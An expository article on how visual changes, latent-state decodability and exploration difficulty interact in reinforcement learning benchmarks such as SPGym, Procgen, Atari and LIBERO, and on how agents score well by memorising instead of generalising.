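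No distance between images is guaranteed to match what a particular agent treats as different. In KAGE-Bench, agents coped well when one background photograph replaced another, but agents trained on a black background nearly always failed when it turned purple. Both changes are large by any reasonable measure. The agents reacted differently because they had learned different things in training, which a distance between images does not capture. RoboART addresses this by measuring distance inside the policy's own network, which is better for predicting when that policy will fail. But each policy then has its own scale, so a benchmark that compares agents needs a fixed, public distance instead.

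Pictures made on demand are also hard to reproduce. RoboART and the Veo simulator rely on commercial models that their owner can update or withdraw, and a new version may draw something different from the same prompt and random seed. Dünkel and colleagues released both their pictures and the adapters that made them, so others can repeat the original test and generate pictures at new strengths. For SPGym, 10,000 test pictures would take up about 212 megabytes, so a designer could easily publish every picture with its measured distance.

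## When does changing the picture change the task after all?

The similarity dials above rest on the assumption that a new picture changes only how a task looks. This is true for SPGym's simulator but only partly true for the player, who can only tell from the picture what the finished puzzle should look like.

### Every new photograph is a jigsaw

Someone solving a 3×3 sliding puzzle of a photograph they know only has to plan the slides. Someone who has never seen the photograph must first work out which arrangement is correct. The eight visible patches can be ordered in 8! = 40,320 ways, but sliding can reach only half of these from any given scramble, so the player must find the one coherent scene among 20,160 candidates. KAGE-Bench has no such step, because the character should run right and climb the same ledges whatever the background.

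The SPGym agents therefore failed almost completely on new photographs because the task had changed, not because they couldn't ignore irrelevant visual detail. New photographs required them to solve jigsaws. Training never did, because an agent that practises on ten photographs can learn the ten finished layouts from the reward. De Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the agents memorise and lack "genuine visual understanding". Memorisation is a good explanation of the result, but the test cannot show what the same agents would have learned if training had required them to solve jigsaws.

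Changing the picture can even make the task impossible. If the tiles carried random speckle, an agent could still learn a fixed pool of pictures by memorising where each patch belongs. On a new speckled picture, however, no player could do better than guess, because all 20,160 candidates would look equally plausible. A new photograph is solvable only because the player can use outside knowledge, for example that a horizon continues across a cut. Replacing photographs with meaningless textures therefore changes what a test on new pictures can measure.

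The penalty in the reward shrinks when a tile slides towards its home position and grows when it slides away, so a player who saw and remembered the rewards could work out where every tile belongs. The PPO and SAC policies receive only the current image, so they can't use this clue on a new photograph unless they continue training.

Methods designed for nuisance variation can struggle even on the training pictures. DBC (deep bisimulation for control), one of the add-ons that de Oliveira and colleagues combined with SAC, trains the encoder to give similar codes to images that lead to similar rewards and next states. This suits tasks where the scenery changes behind the same robot. In SPGym, the same arrangement of tiles looks completely different with another photograph, and the encoder can match the two images only if it has already learned where the patches of both belong. SAC with DBC solved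 every training puzzle with five photographs but only 2 per cent with ten, while plain SAC still solved them all. The team suggests the mismatch between method and task as a possible cause but did not test it. The paper's main text reports a much better result for DBC with ten photographs, but two appendix tables both show the poor one.

### When one image stands for several states

A policy can act only on what the image reveals. Decodability means that each image can come from only one latent state. When it holds, there is a perfect decoder, a function *f*\* with *f*\*(*o*) = *s* for every image *o* that state *s* can produce. When it fails, two or more states can produce the same image, which is known as aliasing.

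SPGym's smallest grid, 2×2, is easy to check by hand. Tile 1 belongs at the top left, tile 2 at the top right, tile 3 at the bottom left and the gap at the bottom right. The 12 reachable arrangements form a ring, so moving the gap around the square in one direction visits all of them before returning to the start. If the photograph shows a clear sky and the three tiles look identical, the player can see only where the gap is, and three of the 12 arrangements look solved.

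| Top row | Bottom row | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 3, gap | already solved |
| 2, 3 | 1, gap | down, right, up, left |
| 3, 1 | 2, gap | right, down, left, up |

The two unsolved boards look the same but need different first moves. The reward is also the same for both, because in each the tiles are four squares from home in total. A policy that always moves the gap in the same direction around the board still solves every scramble, but it takes 6 moves on average, compared with 3.3 for a player who can tell the tiles apart.

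If only tiles 1 and 2 showed the same sky, each image would still match exactly one reachable arrangement, because sliding cannot swap two tiles and leave everything else in place. Likewise, on the 3×3 frame, a photograph with two identical patches still gives 181,440 images for the 181,440 reachable arrangements. With three identical patches, such as a plain sky along the top, there are only 60,480 images, and each one matches three reachable arrangements.

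Patches of a real photograph rarely match exactly. On the 3×3 frame, each patch has 28 × 28 pixels and 2,352 colour values, and a difference in one value is enough to satisfy the definition of decodability. Decodability therefore guarantees little about how easily a network can read the image. Three patches of almost uniform sky may all differ, yet a network may be unable in practice to tell them apart.

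Visual changes that look like nuisances can destroy decodability. If three patches are equally bright and differ only in colour, turning the picture grey makes them identical, so each image could come from any of three arrangements. In KAGE-Bench, a filter strong enough to hide the next ledge would have a similar effect. Under the theorem about induced policies, the drop in score would still result from different actions in the same states, but no policy using only the image could avoid it.

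### A bigger frame is harder to search and harder to see

SPGym can also vary the size of the puzzle grid. Moving from 3×3 to 4×4 multiplies the number of reachable arrangements by about 58 million, from 181,440 to about 10¹³. The number of training steps needed to reach 80 per cent success grew by a much smaller factor, which the table shows for each algorithm.

| Algorithm | Growth with one photograph | Growth with exact tile positions |
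|---|---|---|
| PPO | 14 times | 19 times |
| SAC | 24 times | 8 times |
| DreamerV3 | 5 times | 4 times |

DreamerV3 learned the larger puzzle after 2.26 million steps. By then it could have seen at most one in about 4.6 million of the possible arrangements, so its policy must have worked on boards it had not encountered before. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to how long learning takes.

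If enlarging the frame affected only the search, the growth in training steps should not depend on whether the agent receives a photograph or exact positions. For SAC, the growth was three times as large with a photograph. A 4×4 frame has 15 patches to tell apart instead of eight, and since the image stays at 84 × 84 pixels, each patch has little more than half as many pixels. PPO showed the opposite pattern, and its average of 24.46 million steps for the 4×4 photograph has an error margin of 7.6 million, so the comparison doesn't isolate the added visual difficulty.

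One result suggests that the difficulties of seeing and searching multiply rather than add. The team also trained DreamerV3 on the 4×4 frame with five photographs, and it needed 5.81 million steps. Going from one photograph to five added 3.6 million steps on this frame and 0.8 million on the smaller one. If the two difficulties simply added up, the increase should have been about the same on both frames. Instead, the number of steps grew by a similar factor, 2.6 on the 4×4 frame and 2.9 on the smaller one. However, this is one algorithm on two frames, and the 5.81 million figure has an error margin of 2.2 million steps.

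### Exact positions are not a floor

In SPGym, SAC needed about 672,000 steps when trained on the exact state and about 334,000 when trained on images of one photograph. The exact state was given as one-hot input, in which a 1 marks the tile in each square and the other entries are 0. Each average has an error margin of less than 70,000 steps, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Subtracting the steps needed with the exact state from the steps needed with images is a natural way to measure how much harder images make learning, but here it gives minus 338,000 steps.

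The exact state contains at least as much information as the image, because a player who had it and the photograph could draw the image. The worse result must therefore come from how the agent learns. De Oliveira and colleagues point to the different networks and untuned settings of the agents that read exact positions.

For SAC, the experiments support tuning as part of the explanation. SAC has a setting that controls how strongly it favours random actions. Adjusting this setting automatically worked badly on the puzzle, so the team searched for a good fixed value, using pools with one picture. They therefore tuned SAC on the same image condition in which they tested it. DreamerV3 ran with its default settings and also learned the small puzzle twice as fast from a photograph, so for that algorithm the type of network is the likelier cause.

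A better baseline would keep the network and simplify the picture. The designer could paint each tile a different plain colour and pass the image through the same encoder at the same size. The agent would still have to learn from images, but very simple ones. Comparing its performance on these images and on photographs would show how much the photographs' content lowers performance, without a change of architecture. The designer could also tune each algorithm separately on both.

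Even this floor would be specific to one algorithm. Experiments on a simpler task show that a learner that explores poorly can waste perfect information.

### Learning to see while learning to explore

In *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019) studied this problem with a model they named the block Markov decision process (block MDP). It has a small set of latent states and a possibly infinite set of observations. The current state determines the probabilities of the next state and of the observation. Decodability always holds, so the observations fall into separate blocks, one for each state. An agent that knew the decoder could ignore the images and solve a small problem over the latent states, as the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also explains. But the agent isn't given the decoder and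 never sees the states.

Du and colleagues' method learns the decoder from the dynamics, one time step at a time:

1. Start from states the agent can already reach and recognise, take random actions, and record the image that follows each one.
2. Train a model to predict, from the new image alone, which earlier state and action came before it.
3. Group the images for which the predictions agree. Images of the same state have the same possible pasts, so each group should correspond to one latent state.
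4. Work out how to reach each group, and repeat from there for the next time step.

Seeing and exploring depend on each other here, because the agent must visit a state to learn what it looks like and must recognise where it is to plan how to reach the next one.

The team tested the method on a simulated combination lock with H steps and four actions at each. In the simplest version, two of the four actions keep the agent on course and the other two lead to a dead end. Random play therefore reaches the end with probability 2⁻ᴴ, or about once in 33,000 attempts for H = 15. The team compared three agents:

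- Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, received the exact states and explored by occasional random actions. It could not solve locks of 15 or more steps within 100,000 attempts.
- A version of Q-learning that deliberately seeks out less familiar actions also received the exact states, and solved the locks quickly.
- Du and colleagues' method received observations in which random bits surrounded the code for the state. It needed about five times as many attempts as the second version of Q-learning, at every length of lock.

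Having exact states thus helped less than exploring well. Reading the observations multiplied the number of attempts by a constant factor of five instead of adding a fixed number, which resembles the DreamerV3 result. When the team added random noise to the code, so that decodability no longer held strictly, performance gradually got worse. With the strongest noise, a neural network decoder failed on locks of 30 steps.

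The theory also gives a guarantee. For deterministic dynamics, the number of attempts needed to learn how to reach every state is at most of the order

M² K² H log|G|,

where M is the largest number of latent states possible at any one step, K is the number of actions, and G is the set of candidate functions for reading the images. Smaller logarithmic factors are left out. The number of possible images does not appear, which seems to suggest that SPGym's 18 million images for 100 photographs are harmless in themselves.

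The number of photographs, *p*, can enter the formula in two ways. If the agent has to learn separately where the eight patches of each photograph belong, there are 40,320 candidates for one photograph and 40,320ᵖ for *p* of them, so log|G| is 10.6*p*. Ten times as many photographs then make the guarantee ten times weaker. If the candidates included a general rule for matching edges, log|G| need not grow with *p* at all. The model also assumes that each observation is drawn afresh, whereas SPGym keeps one photograph for a whole episode. Counting the photograph as part of the latent state fixes the mismatch, but the number of states then grows with *p*.

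The guarantee is also far too loose to predict training times. With M = 181,440, K = 4 and H = 1,000, it allows about 5 × 10¹⁴ attempts even before including the last factor, whereas DreamerV3 solved one photograph in under half a million steps. It is still useful because it shows which quantities matter and that the difficulty of reading images multiplies the difficulty of reaching states.

### Why exploring can be harder than predicting

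*Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) proves that reinforcement learning on images can be unmanageable even when a network could easily learn to recognise states from labelled images, contrary to what researchers often assume. The paper compares two problems in block MDPs. In prediction, the learner gets images with labels that depend on the latent state and must predict the label of a new image. In exploration, the learner must find policies that reach every latent state as reliably as possible.

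Their simplest example has two latent states, 0 and 1, and an action that either keeps the state or flips it. Each observation contains a random string of bits and one check bit. The check bit is the state, flipped if a secret selection of the random bits contains an odd number of 1s. Noise then flips the check bit almost half the time. Each observation also contains an encrypted copy of the state, so knowing the secret would be enough to decode every observation.

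Suppose that the check bit is right 60 per cent of the time. A learner with labelled examples knows the state, can remove it from the check bit, and is left with a clue about the secret that is 60 per cent reliable. An agent that explores has no labels. It can only compare the two observations from one episode, which cancels the unknown state but combines both lots of noise. The comparison is right when both check bits are right or both are wrong, so its reliability is

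0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

Detecting an edge of 2 percentage points takes about 25 times as much data as detecting one of 10. The proof also assumes that the computing time for finding the secret grows faster than any fixed power as the edge shrinks, which is an unproven variant of a standard assumption in cryptography. Under this assumption, Golowich and colleagues construct longer tasks in which the ratio of computing time for exploration to computing time for prediction is as large as any chosen power of the problem's size.

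The theorem shows that images can be easy to classify and still add a lot of difficulty. It does not show that this happens in SPGym, where the images are photographs rather than ciphers and the agent gets a reward at every step that depends on the tile positions and therefore acts as a kind of label.

The same work identifies cases where exploration reduces to prediction, and one of them resembles SPGym. If the dynamics are deterministic and every episode starts in the same state, a fixed list of actions always ends in the same state. An agent can replay the list over many episodes to collect images of that state, then train a classifier to check whether two lists lead to different states. SPGym's slides are deterministic, but the argument doesn't apply because episodes start from random scrambles, so the same slides end on different boards. It would apply if every episode started from the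 same scramble, but an agent could then succeed by repeating one list of moves without looking at the images.

A simulator can also help by letting the agent return to any observation it has already seen. Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, show that, under a mild technical condition, the ability to predict labels that depend on a pair of images is necessary and sufficient for exploration in block MDPs. If the agent can return to earlier observations, ordinary prediction from single images is enough. A physical robot can seldom do this, but a program that stores the board as a short list of numbers could do it with little computation.

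### Can the two difficulties be added?

In general they cannot. *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (Amortila, Foster and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that needs no cryptography. The paper uses branching trees, but the example works equally well with buildings. There are N buildings, each with N rooms, and the agent reaches a room by a series of left and right turns. It starts in a random building, and the prize is in the room whose number matches the building's true number. The agent knows the full layout, but the number displayed on every building is off by the same unknown amount.

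With N = 1,024, reaching a room takes ten turns. Acting and seeing are each easy on their own. An agent that knew the true building number would find the prize on its first attempt, and one labelled example, with the displayed number beside the true one, would reveal the shift. The agent in the combined task gets neither the true number nor a labelled example. Each attempt tests one possible shift, so it needs about 512 attempts on average. Amortila and colleagues prove that any method needs at least on the order of N/log N attempts. If we added the separate difficulties of acting and seeing, we would expect only one or two.

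A new photograph in SPGym poses a similar problem, but the unknown is the arrangement of patches instead of the shift. The photograph is far easier to learn because the agent gets a reward after every move, whereas in the buildings it learns only whether it has won.

The difficulties do add up under one condition, which is that the simulator reveals the true latent states after each training episode. Let the agent train for T rounds of K episodes, learning a better decoder between rounds. Call the shortfall of its final policy, compared with the best possible return, its risk. Amortila and colleagues show that

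expected risk from images ≤ expected risk from exact states after K episodes + (2K/T) × E(T),

where E(T) is the expected number of states the decoder misidentifies over the T rounds. The first term is the cost of learning to act and the second is the cost of learning to see. With a suitable way of learning the decoder, E(T) stays below roughly H log|Φ| however long training lasts, where Φ is the set of candidate decoders, so the second term shrinks towards zero. This is an upper limit, so it does not conflict with SAC learning faster from a photograph than from tile positions.

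*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) describes a similarly simple method for when the true states are available in training. The learner fits a decoder to images labelled with their states, finds the best policy for those states, and then applies that policy to the decoder's output. SPGym's simulator tracks the true arrangement at every step, so its users could train agents this way. That would be a different problem from the one de Oliveira and colleagues studied, in which the encoder has to learn from the reward or from the images themselves.

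### Measuring the difficulties afterwards

A designer who can't separate looks from dynamics in advance can measure how much each contributes in a finished game. Govindarajan, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this for the 16 Procgen games in *Diagnosing and exploiting the computational demands of videos games*. Their procedure, the Learning Challenge Diagnosticator, gives each game two scores.

1. For the perceptual score φ, they train agents on three versions of the images: the original frames, frames that only separate objects from background, and frames that label every kind of object. The rewards stay the same. The score reflects how much the simplified images improve the agents' results.
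2. For the reinforcement learning score ψ, all the agents get the fully labelled frames, so that seeing is as easy as possible. The team then pays out each reward with probability 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 and enlarges it to compensate. At 0.25, a reward of 1 becomes a reward of 4 that arrives a quarter of the time. The best policy is unchanged, but the agent learns from a patchier signal. The score reflects how much the results change.
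3. They rescale both scores so that the lowest game gets 0 and the highest gets 1.

The results come from levels the agents had not played in training. They use the whole learning curve, so a game's score reflects how quickly the agents learned as well as their final success. The PPO results sort the games as follows.

| | Learning from reward is easier | Learning from reward is harder |
|---|---|---|
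| **Seeing is easier** | Fruitbot, Jumper, Miner, Heist, Chaser, Bossfight | Bigfish, Leaper |
| **Seeing is harder** | Caveflyer, Dodgeball, Plunder, Coinrun, Ninja, Climber, Starpilot | Maze |

In Plunder, for instance, the player must shoot the objects that match a cue, a simple rule that nonetheless requires comparing shapes. Both scores correlated significantly with those from a second algorithm, phasic policy gradient, so they are not specific to PPO.

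As an independent check on the perceptual score, the team trained a visual network to pick out objects by predicting the next frame of each game, without any reward, and gave its output to the agents. Only the games with high perceptual scores improved as a group. The network helped least in Leaper, where players must recognise colours, which its output did not preserve. An average over all 16 games would have hidden the benefit, which is a good reason to diagnose a benchmark before using it to rank methods.

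Unlike SPGym's one-hot baseline, the labelled frames are still images, so an agent can process them with the same kind of network. The procedure takes about 450 training runs and more than 10,000 GPU hours, and it requires a game whose graphics and rewards the researcher can edit.

The scores are also relative to the 16 games. A score of 0 marks the easiest game, which may still be hard, and adding a harder game could lower the other scores. A φ of 0.6 and a ψ of 0.6 are not equal amounts of difficulty. Making rewards sparser is only one way to make learning harder. It doesn't lengthen the chain of correct moves before the first reward, which is the reason random exploration fails in the combination lock.

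A reader also cannot add the two scores to get a game's total difficulty. Govindarajan and colleagues measured ψ on labelled frames because they thought raw images might interact non-linearly with sparse rewards. This keeps the two effects separate, but it never tests raw images with the sparsest rewards. The procedure covers six of the 12 combinations of three kinds of image and four reward probabilities. Running the other six would show, for each game, whether poor vision and sparse rewards together reduce performance more than their separate effects predict.

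## When does a benchmark reward memorisation?

Some benchmarks give high scores to agents that neither read the images nor choose sensible moves, although a high score usually suggests that an agent can do both. An agent may repeat a sequence of moves that worked before, follow a cue that happens to track its progress, memorise the training levels individually, or press the same buttons throughout. No single test detects all of these strategies.

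### Repeating moves that worked before

In the original Arcade Learning Environment, the software that most researchers use to run Atari 2600 games, every game started in the same state and the same joystick moves always had the same result. Nothing forced an agent to look at the screen. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe an algorithm designed to exploit this, which they call the Brute:

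1. It stores each sequence of moves and frames as a branch of a tree, with the rewards that followed.
2. It works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the best total reward reachable from each point.
3. It follows the best branch found so far, with an occasional random move to look for a better one.

The Brute uses frames only as labels and learns nothing general from them, yet in an earlier comparison it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

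Machado and colleagues propose sticky actions as a remedy. At every frame, with probability ς, the environment repeats the previous action instead of the agent's new choice. They ran the Brute and DQN (deep Q-network, an early algorithm for learning from images) for 50 million frames on five games, with ς = 0 and with ς = 0.25. The table shows average scores over the last 100 episodes.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
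|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic versions of Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN. With sticky actions, the Brute lost at least 62 per cent of its score on every game, while DQN never lost more than 11 per cent.

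When an agent switches to a new button, the probability that the switch takes effect *k* frames late is 0.75 × 0.25ᵏ. (The paper swaps the two probabilities, which contradicts its own definition.) The average delay is a third of a frame, and an agent that watches the screen can adjust to it. But a memorised sequence with 20 switches has only a 0.3 per cent chance (0.75²⁰) of running exactly on time.

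Other remedies have weaknesses that sticky actions avoid. Some researchers begin each game with a random number of idle frames, but the game is deterministic from then on, so this prevents only the simplest kind of replay. In Freeway, the idle frames have no effect. Random starts work better when they differ more, as in SPGym, where a puzzle can begin from any of 181,440 arrangements. Another option is to replace some of the agent's moves with random ones, but in Q\*bert a single wrong move can send the character off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent can usually cancel a dangerous move by releasing the joystick in time.

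### A timer that counts the steps

An agent without memory cannot count its own steps, so it can repeat a long sequence of actions only if something on the screen indicates the current step. The timer in *Sonic the Hedgehog* can do this. Song and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels, rewarding them for moving right, until they earned 5,000 per episode. Agents that saw only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, also reached 5,000.

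The team then trained agents on the normal image with a black rectangle over the scoreboard, and tested them on 11 new levels. The average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, gains of 8 and 11 per cent. These gains are two to three times the standard deviation of 40 between runs. The agents still earned far less than 5,000, so the scoreboard probably explains only a small part of their difficulty with new levels. The test rewards are not strictly comparable with 5,000, because they are averaged over starting points along each level.

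Covering a misleading cue is harder when the cue is part of the game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2025) describes an example from Pong. The opponent's paddle moves up and down with the ball, so an agent can use it to work out how high the ball is. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, mark the ball and both paddles, so an observer would conclude that the agent is following the ball. But agents do worse when the opponent is invisible, or when it stays still while the ball flies towards the agent.

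### Learning the levels by heart

An agent can also learn each training level separately, but this gets harder as levels are added. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) measured how many levels it takes to prevent this. They built CoinRun, a jump-and-run game that generates each level from a numbered seed. The agent starts at the far left and is rewarded only for collecting a coin at the far right.

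The team trained nine PPO agents for 256 million steps each and repeated the whole experiment five times. Eight agents trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth had a practically unlimited supply and encountered about two million. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on training levels, and a gap was still noticeable with 16,000. The agents with the unlimited supply did best on new levels.

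The Procgen study by Cobbe and colleagues extended the experiment to 16 games, with 100 to 100,000 training levels and 200 million steps. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In many games, once the training set was large enough, agents trained on more levels also did better on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the easier levels in a large set, which teach skills useful on the harder ones.

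These counts are much higher than in KAGE-Bench, where three background photographs were enough. But Procgen's levels differ in more than their images, so the counts do not show how many levels the agents needed just to handle new visuals.

The Procgen team also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, to imitate Atari games. Each episode began at level one and ended if the agent failed. In most games, agents learned to complete the first several levels, but tests on random sequences of levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

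Both studies, from 2019 and 2020, found that larger networks did better on new levels. In CoinRun, adding random actions during training narrowed the gap between performance on training levels and new levels more than standard remedies such as altering the training images. But Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2018) found that agents often memorised mazes despite sticky actions and random starts.

Later work has shown that a score on new levels can also be misleading. Because the coin in CoinRun is always at the far right, an agent can get the full score on every new level by running to the end and ignoring the coin. Delfosse and colleagues cite *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (di Langosco and colleagues, 2022) as evidence that generated levels do not stop agents from learning the wrong goal.

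### Holding down two buttons

In KAGE-Bench, a policy that always presses right and jump succeeds 59 per cent of the time, which makes it a useful baseline for the trained agents. Under test conditions, the agents did worse than this baseline in five of the six groups of tests, with success rates ranging from 11 per cent with filters to 56 per cent with distractors. A success rate of 50 per cent on unfamiliar images is therefore no evidence that an agent is using the images.

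The return gives the opposite impression. Cherepanov and colleagues report an average return of −5,000.3 for this policy, compared with roughly −120 to −220 for trained agents in most groups. It is even lower than the −3,892 of a random player, because each jump costs 10 and the policy jumps at all 500 steps. With the default rewards, the return after *n* steps without progress is about

0.2 × (500 − *n*) − 0.1 × 500 − 10 × 500 − 5*n* = −4,950 − 5.2*n*,

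so a return of −5,000.3 means that the policy gets stuck for about ten steps per episode. An episode fails if the agent loses more than about ten steps, so a typical run of this policy is close to the line between success and failure.

### Easier games, lower scores

Delfosse and colleagues tested whether Atari agents had learned a game or only one exact version of it. Their software, HackAtari, alters a game by changing values in the console's memory during play. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they stopped the cars. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and the coconuts the monkeys throw. In Space Invaders, they moved the player's shields sideways by one or three pixels.

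The agents had trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions at 0.25, so they had not just learned a fixed sequence of moves. The team compared them with people on 15 games and one altered version of each. IMPALA, which trains a larger network on many copies of a game at once, lost more than half its score on ten of the 15 games, and the other algorithms lost even more. The human participants practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and altered games for 15 minutes each. They did better on the altered version of 13 games, slightly worse on Bank Heist and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another.

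The team chose the 15 alterations because most agents did badly on them and people seemed likely to cope, so the comparison exaggerates the typical gap between agents and people. On a broader set of about 30 alterations to 17 games, every algorithm's performance still fell a lot, but IMPALA's average stayed above human level. People also start with knowledge that the agents lack, such as what a parked car is.

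The cause of the failures is less clear than the drop in scores. Stopping the cars changes the dynamics as well as the images, and the agents had never seen a road full of stationary cars. Colour changes hardly affected agents that work from a list of objects instead of pixels, but these agents still lost a lot of their score on most changes to the rules. This suggests that unfamiliar images are not the only problem.

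### Robot tests that repeat the training scenes

In LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, a robot arm follows a written instruction, for example to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Most systems tested on it are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and text into movements. These models usually learn by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but a benchmark can reward memorisation in either case.

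Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO tests models on their training tasks. The instruction, scene, objects and goal stay the same, and the objects' starting positions differ only slightly. The team altered these features one at a time and tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, which had all scored above 90 per cent on the standard tasks, with 50 episodes per task. When the team moved the objects or changed the task, success fell to nearly zero, though π0.5 still succeeded 38 per cent of the time on one group of tasks with moved objects. When the team removed a bottle from the scene, the arm still closed its grip where the bottle usually stood. It also made its usual movement when the instruction was a string of random letters.

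*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table shows the success rates of three of the models, in per cent.

| What changes | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Background textures | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |
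| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |

Memorised movements would explain the large losses in the last two rows. A recorded movement that starts from a different pose ends in the wrong place, and moving the camera puts a familiar object in an unfamiliar part of the image.

Some of the apparent robustness in the table is also misleading. On one group of tasks, rewording the instructions made little difference to OpenVLA-OFT because it ignored them. The model did almost as well when Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank. When they changed the instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, success fell to nearly zero, and models tended to reach for the original object.

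Fei and colleagues conclude that some models replay a memorised movement instead of relying on what they see. But replay cannot be the whole explanation, because success fell to nearly zero when they blacked out all the cameras, which would not have affected a pure replay. When they blacked out only the outside camera, three models with a camera on the robot's wrist still succeeded 43 to 67 per cent of the time.

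He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, show how a policy can depend on its cameras and still memorise. A diffusion policy generates movements in the way that a diffusion model generates pictures. He and colleagues trained one to grasp a cup, using 30 demonstrations with the cup in a different place each time. They then measured how closely each new movement copied a demonstration, with the score

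similarity = 1 − *d*/*D*,

where *d* is the average distance between the new movement and the nearest demonstration, and *D* is the distance between that demonstration and the next nearest. An exact copy scores 1, and a movement halfway between two demonstrations scores 0.5. The policy almost always reproduced one of the demonstrations, even with the cup between two training positions or with a picture of a cat or a dog in front of the camera.

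He and colleagues conclude that the policy uses the image to look up the most similar training scene and then replays the movement that went with it. Such a policy would fail with black cameras, because it would look up the wrong scene, and would also fail when an object was moved far from its training positions. This would explain the results of both LIBERO studies, although He and colleagues did not test the same models.

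Newer models do much better on altered scenes. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (June 2026) ranked 14 models on LIBERO-Plus, and π0.5 came first with 84.6 per cent. A few months later, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported a model that scored 87.8 per cent on altered tasks and 98.2 per cent on unaltered ones. Some models still do much worse when the camera moves. The *ΔWAM* model fell to 60.9 per cent, and the new model in the June ranking to 9.8 per cent.

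More varied training helps with some changes more than others. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations from altered scenes. Its success rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent with a moved camera, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent with a new starting pose. The same software generated the training and test alterations, so the camera result may overstate how well the model would cope with other changes of viewpoint. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) instead describes a model that learned LIBERO without demonstrations, by reinforcement learning alone. Its success rose from 1.6 to 74.4 per cent, and the paper reports that it remains robust when the scenes and tasks change.

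### Checks a designer can run

Each of the following checks catches some of these habits and misses others.

| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test on levels, pictures or scenes absent from training | Learning the training set by heart | A cue or habit that also works on the new set, such as running right in CoinRun |
| Hide all or part of the observation | Success that does not depend on the hidden part | Misleading cues in the part that remains |
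| Replay a successful run's actions from other starting states | Tasks that a fixed sequence can solve | Policies that look up one of many memorised sequences |
| Run policies that always press the same buttons | Tasks that need little or no vision | Simple habits with more than one step |
| Make the task easier | Skills that work only in the exact training version | The reason for the failure |

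A test on new instances can detect memorisation only if it changes what the agent may have memorised. SPGym's random scrambles give an agent boards it has not seen, but only tests with new photographs showed that agents had memorised the pictures. LIBERO varied the objects' positions, but too little to expose memorisation.

An observation can be hidden throughout training or only at test time. Song and colleagues trained their agents from the start with only the scoreboard, which shows that the scoreboard was enough to reach the target reward. Fei and colleagues blacked out the cameras of models that had trained with normal images. A model that still succeeds does not need the images, but one that fails may have been using them well or may be reacting badly to an input it had never seen. Retraining without the images takes longer but gives a clearer answer.

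If a benchmark is supposed to change only the images, a recorded solution should still work from the same starting state with a new renderer, which confirms that the dynamics are the same. It should usually fail from a different starting state, or the benchmark can be solved from memory. *La-JEPA* (2026) reports only the easier, same-state test, in which 1,777 of 2,000 recorded LIBERO demonstrations succeeded when replayed. Replaying them from LIBERO's test positions would show how much of a typical score needs any vision.

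Fixed-button policies take almost no compute to run because they need no training. KAGE-Env has only eight actions, so a designer can test all of them in minutes and publish the best result next to the trained agents' scores. In the 3×3 puzzle, pressing one direction repeatedly solves only four of the 181,440 arrangements.

The designer of a simplified variant needs evidence that the task is easier. Delfosse and colleagues used human players for this. A scripted player that reads the latent state would take less effort and would also show whether a change to the rules had made the task impossible.

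### When memorising is good enough

Memorising is a reasonable solution if the agent will only encounter what it trained on. An SPGym agent that has memorised ten photographs is good enough for a puzzle game that uses only those ten, and a robot bolted to the floor may face the same few object positions for years.

He and colleagues argue that memorising helps when demonstrations are scarce, because a network cannot learn general movements from so few examples. To test this, they replaced the diffusion policy with a lookup table. Their program converts each camera image into a short code, finds the training image with the nearest code, and replays the movement recorded with it. On small datasets it performed as well as the diffusion policy, with 0.34 per cent of the computing time and 0.85 per cent of the memory. It can also raise an alarm when even the nearest training image is too different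 from the current one, so that the robot does not, for example, reach for a missing bottle.

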